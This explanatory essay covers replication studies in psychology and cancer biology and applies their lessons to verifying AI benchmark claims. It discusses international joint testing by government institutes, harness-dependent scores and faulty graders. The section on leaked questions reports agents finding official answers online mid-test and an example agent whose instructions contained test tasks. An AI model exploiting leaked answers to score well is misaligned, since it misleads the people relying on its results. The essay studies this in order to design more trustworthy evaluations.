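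Richard Klein and colleagues published the first large study of this kind, *Many Labs 1*, in 2014. Teams tested 13 psychological effects on 36 groups of participants, 6,344 people in all. Ten effects replicated clearly, one weakly and two not at all. In 2018, *Many Labs 2*, also led by Klein, tested 28 findings on 125 groups from 36 countries and territories. Fifteen of the 28 replicated by the usual standard, a statistically significant effect in the original direction. The median effect size was 0.60 in the original studies and 0.15 in the replications.

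Researchers whose finding fails to replicate often reply that the new participants were the wrong kind of people. Klein's teams could test this explanation and found little support for it. Results varied between groups by more than chance in 11 of the 28 cases, and most of those were among the strongest effects. Only one effect had a τ above 0.20. Of the effects that were close to zero overall, only one varied significantly between groups, so a finding that failed generally failed everywhere. A single failed replication can't show whether a finding fails everywhere, which is why it so easily starts the experimenters' regress.

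Other large projects assigned each finding to one team. This let them check many more findings, but when a replication failed, they couldn't tell whether the cause was the team or a weak finding. In November 2011 the psychologist Brian Nosek began one such project, to repeat 100 studies published in 2008. About 270 researchers contributed, and the results appeared in 2015. Among the original studies, 97% reported significant results, compared with 36% of the replications.

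A sister project on cancer biology started in 2013 and reported its main results in 2021. It planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers but completed only 50, from 23 papers, and the typical effect was 85% smaller than the original. None of the papers described its experiments fully enough for someone else to repeat them, so the team had to ask the original authors, who were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments and gave no help or never replied for 32%. Outsiders who want to rerun an AI laboratory's test without knowing its harness also depend on the laboratory for the missing details.

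The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, an American charity, paid for both projects. The psychologists were mostly volunteers who became co-authors, while the cancer project hired commercial and university laboratories.

The most recent project is part of SCORE, the DARPA programme that also tested whether analysts could reproduce published numbers. DARPA wanted automated ways to judge how far to trust a research claim and needed real replications to test them. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) drew on 1,500 eligible papers from 2009 to 2018. Teams started replications of 198 and finished 164. The organisers recruited openly, largely through social media, and set the conditions for co-authorship in advance. An editor and reviewers, including an original author where one agreed, examined each plan before the work began.

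By the usual standard, 49% of the 164 papers replicated. The typical replication had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect of the original size, so small samples don't explain most of the failures. Several teams followed the same protocol for only three claims, so SCORE provides a great deal of evidence about how often findings replicate but very little about how much results differ between teams.

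### What counts as success

Tyner and colleagues measured replication success in 13 ways, and the 49% comes from one of them. The share of papers that replicated ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%, depending on the measure.

The lowest replication rate comes from counting an effect as replicated only if the original estimate falls within the replication's margin of error. A precise replication that finds a real effect at half the original size fails this test. The highest rate comes from combining the old and new data and checking whether an effect remains. This test is generous because the original studies had all found an effect, which biases the combined result towards finding one. The 2015 project's rates also varied with the test used, though less widely, from 36% to 68%.

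These measures suit different claims. Suppose the invented laboratory had said that its model passes 60% of single attempts, and ten teams together found 54%, with a margin of error of 3 points. The claim that the model passes more than half would have replicated, but the claim that it passes 60% would not. A claim to beat a rival's 50% would depend on whether the teams had tested the rival in the same way. The protocol should therefore set the measure, and the number that would count as failure, before the teams begin.

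### Seven years is too long

SCORE began in 2019 and reported in 2026. A delay that long is tolerable in the social sciences, where people still rely on papers from 2009, but an AI company would have replaced its model many times in that time.

Most of the delay in these projects would not occur when testing AI models. SCORE's organisers had to match each paper with a team that had the right expertise, get ethical approval at many institutions, and recruit participants or find new data. Evaluators don't have to recruit a model, and software can test it on many tasks at once. As with preregistration, evaluators could settle the protocol and the list of teams before the model exists, leaving only running the tests and comparing the results for launch week.

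### Joint tests by government institutes

The closest thing in AI to a many-laboratory study comes from a network of government institutes, founded in 2024 and now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members include the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya (UK AISI, 2026).

Its first exercise took place in October and November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model with downloadable weights, and met weekly to compare notes. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports what happened on two old and easy tests:

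| Institute | School mathematics problems, first result | After joint debugging | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 96.4% | 82.7 |

On the mathematics test, all three institutes used the same general method, and two of them used identical worked examples. Singapore's first score, 89.9%, was still more than six points below the American one. The institutes shared their code and records, and traced the differences to how their programs extracted the final answer and how much text they let the model write. If Singapore had worked alone, it would have had little reason to doubt its score.

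The reading scores differed for another reason. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two teams used basic ones. No one had made a mistake, so debugging could not remove the difference. The institutes concluded that it would help to register experiments and agree on methods beforehand. They also found that a range of scores across prompting strategies described the model better than a single number.

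Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led a second exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. It was the network's largest up to then, but it was further from the many-laboratory design because members mostly divided the work instead of repeating it.

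*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore ran the main tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Other members translated tasks and marked the answers in their own languages. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the two AI models used as graders disagreed with human markers on about 23% and 28% of cases, and were usually more lenient. If ten teams relied on one such grader, their results could agree closely and still be badly wrong.

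In the part on hacking, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office first ran the same baseline, with ten attempts per task, and then each changed different settings. Raising the randomness of the models' output lowered one model's accuracy and barely affected the other's. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. The test machines had faults in 13% to 40% of the tasks the models failed, so the models' scores may have been too low.

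The exercises were meant to improve testing methods, not to judge products, and the third did not name its models, so readers can't use it to check any company's claim. The network has the members and, after three exercises, much of the experience needed to run a many-laboratory test of a score that a company reports at launch. For such a test, its members would have to agree to name the model and publish every institute's result.

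### Leaderboards and independent scorers

A leaderboard takes the opposite approach, with one team testing many models in the same way. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes a large academic example run from Princeton. The team tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service, which took 21,730 runs and about $40,000 of computing. Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and Princeton funded the work, and OpenAI gave credits for running its models. Using hundreds of virtual machines at once cut the time for an evaluation from weeks to hours.

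Models had been hard to compare before this. Kapoor and colleagues found that only two of the nine benchmarks had ever been used to test four or more of their models in the same harness. In their own tests, letting a model reason for longer did not improve its accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. Harnesses built for the benchmark generally beat a general-purpose one on all three benchmarks where they tried both.

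A common harness makes a comparison fair only if it suits every model equally well. In late 2025 the Princeton team tested Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, which asks an agent to rerun the code behind a scientific paper and answer questions about the results. It scored 42% in the team's harness, CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then told the team that the model did far better in Claude Code, the company's own harness. The team checked and agreed, and published the scores in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*:

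| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |

Judged by the first column alone, Anthropic's newer Opus model looks worse than the older one, but the second column reverses the order. The leaderboard's page for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists a score of 33% in the team's general-purpose harness, so three reasonable setups gave Opus 4.5 scores of 33%, 42% and 78%.

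Only some of these gaps are convincing. The benchmark has 45 tasks, and the leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists one run for each of these entries. With so few tasks, a score near 50% has a margin of about 15 points either way. The 36-point gap for Opus 4.5 is too large to be chance, but the 9-point gap for Opus 4.1 could easily be chance. This fits Liu and Han's results, in which only particular pairings of model and harness stood out.

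Carlini, unlike the Princeton team, had an interest in a higher score, and they worked well together. The claimant knew how to get the best from its model, and the Princeton team checked the result and published both figures. They also found the gap within about a week.

Two other independent scorers work on a larger scale. Epoch AI, which tested the released o3 on FrontierMath, runs benchmarks on many companies' models. Artificial Analysis runs a fixed set of tests on most major models and combines the scores into an index. Each can show when a company's figure looks too high, but relying on a single scorer has the same weakness as relying on a single harness.

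Having several scorers would help only if people compared their results. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which more than one organisation had reported the same measurement for the same model, and in 94 of them (52%) the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Some of those differences may be due to chance, which the threshold ignores. Readers usually can't tell, because the reports leave out the settings. When a developer and an outsider had both published a score, the outsiders had reported about 17% of the basic details needed for a rerun, and the developers had reported none.

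### Ten teams test the invented laboratory's model

Suppose ten outside teams test the invented laboratory's model on its 200 expert tasks. Each team runs the tasks three times in the laboratory's harness and three times in a harness it chooses. The score is the share of single attempts that pass. Repeated runs by one team have a standard deviation of about 2 points, so by chance alone the teams' three-run averages should have a standard deviation of 2 / √3, or about 1.2 points.

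In the laboratory's harness, the teams get 41, 42, 42, 43, 43, 43, 44, 44, 44 and 44%. In their own harnesses, they get 28, 31, 34, 36, 38, 39, 41, 43, 46 and 54%.

| | Laboratory's harness | Teams' own harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 43% | 39% |
| Standard deviation between teams (*S*) | 1.1 points | 7.6 points |
| Standard deviation expected from chance | 1.2 points | 1.2 points |
| Spread beyond chance (τ) | 0 | 7.5 points |

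The left-hand column confirms the laboratory's own figure of 43% for single attempts. The teams' results vary no more than repeated runs by one team would, so the laboratory described its harness well enough for other teams to use it. If the laboratory had released only this column, the result would look very reliable.

In the right-hand column, nearly all the variation comes from the choice of harness, and more runs would not reduce it. The average is fairly well established at between 34% and 44%. But an eleventh team using its own harness should expect a score from about 21% to 57%, which is the more useful range for a company planning to build the model into its own software.

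The data support this headline: "Our model passed 43% of attempts at 200 tasks in our harness, and between 28% and 54% in ten others." They don't justify reporting the original 60%, which no team reached on single attempts with any harness, or 54% alone, which is the highest of ten results.

The same design could support a claim that a model leads the field, even though the scores vary so much. If every team also ran a rival's model in both harnesses, and the laboratory's model scored higher in nine of the ten outside harnesses, the lead would be real for most users. A harness that lowers both models' scores might leave the gap between them unchanged.

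### Cost, shared mistakes and leaked questions

The ten teams would make 12,000 attempts. The computing would cost about $13,000 at $1.10 an attempt, the price Koc and colleagues paid for GPT-6 Astra on everyday tasks. Staff time would probably cost more, since Kapoor and colleagues say that setting up one benchmark could take a person a week before the team built shared software. For a test that costs $1,700 an attempt, the 12,000 attempts would cost about $20 million.

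Very expensive tests don't need ten teams. Three institutes exposed Singapore's six-point error, and two would have been enough. Three teams give only a rough estimate of τ, but they can still show that a headline depends on one unusual setup. SCORE also offers a cheaper design for claims that come with raw data. The Center for Open Science reports that at least five independent analysts reanalysed the data behind each of 100 papers. About 74% of the analyses reached the original conclusion, but only 34% came within a narrow margin of the original result. Ten analysts could reanalyse the invented laboratory's 600 results in a few days without running the model.

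A more serious problem is that teams using the same tasks share any faults in them. When the Princeton team checked Opus 4.5's CORE-Bench answers by hand, it found that the automatic grader had wrongly failed several correct ones and that one task had become impossible because a dataset was no longer online. Correcting these errors raised the score from 78% to 95%. Ten teams using the original grader would all have reported about 78%. The errors had gone unnoticed while the best agents scored around 20%, because few of them got far enough to give a correct answer that the grader did not expect.

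Another benchmark, which simulates airline customer service, had the opposite fault. Its official code included an example agent whose instructions contained some of the test's tasks. Kapoor and colleagues found this only after paying for the runs, when they searched the records with an AI tool, and they discarded the results. Any other team that used the same agent would also have got inflated scores. Organisers can reduce this risk by asking some teams to write new tasks and their own grading rules, and by having people read a sample of transcripts from every team.

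Involving more teams also gives more people access to the questions, and any of them could leak them into a later model's training data. Agents can also find answers during a test. Kapoor and colleagues recorded eight cases on a web-research benchmark in which an agent found the official answer online. Organisers have several partial defences. The Princeton team encrypts the records it publishes and holds a second, undisclosed set of papers in reserve for CORE-Bench. Teams that must send their questions to a company's servers could use a secure enclave like the one Google DeepMind and AVERI tried.

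Dividing the task writing among the teams would help with both faulty and leaked tasks. Each of the ten teams could write 20 tasks and share them with the others only when the runs begin. A leak by one team before then would expose a tenth of the test. If a later model improved sharply on one team's tasks and hardly at all on the other nine sets, the organisers would know which tasks to check.
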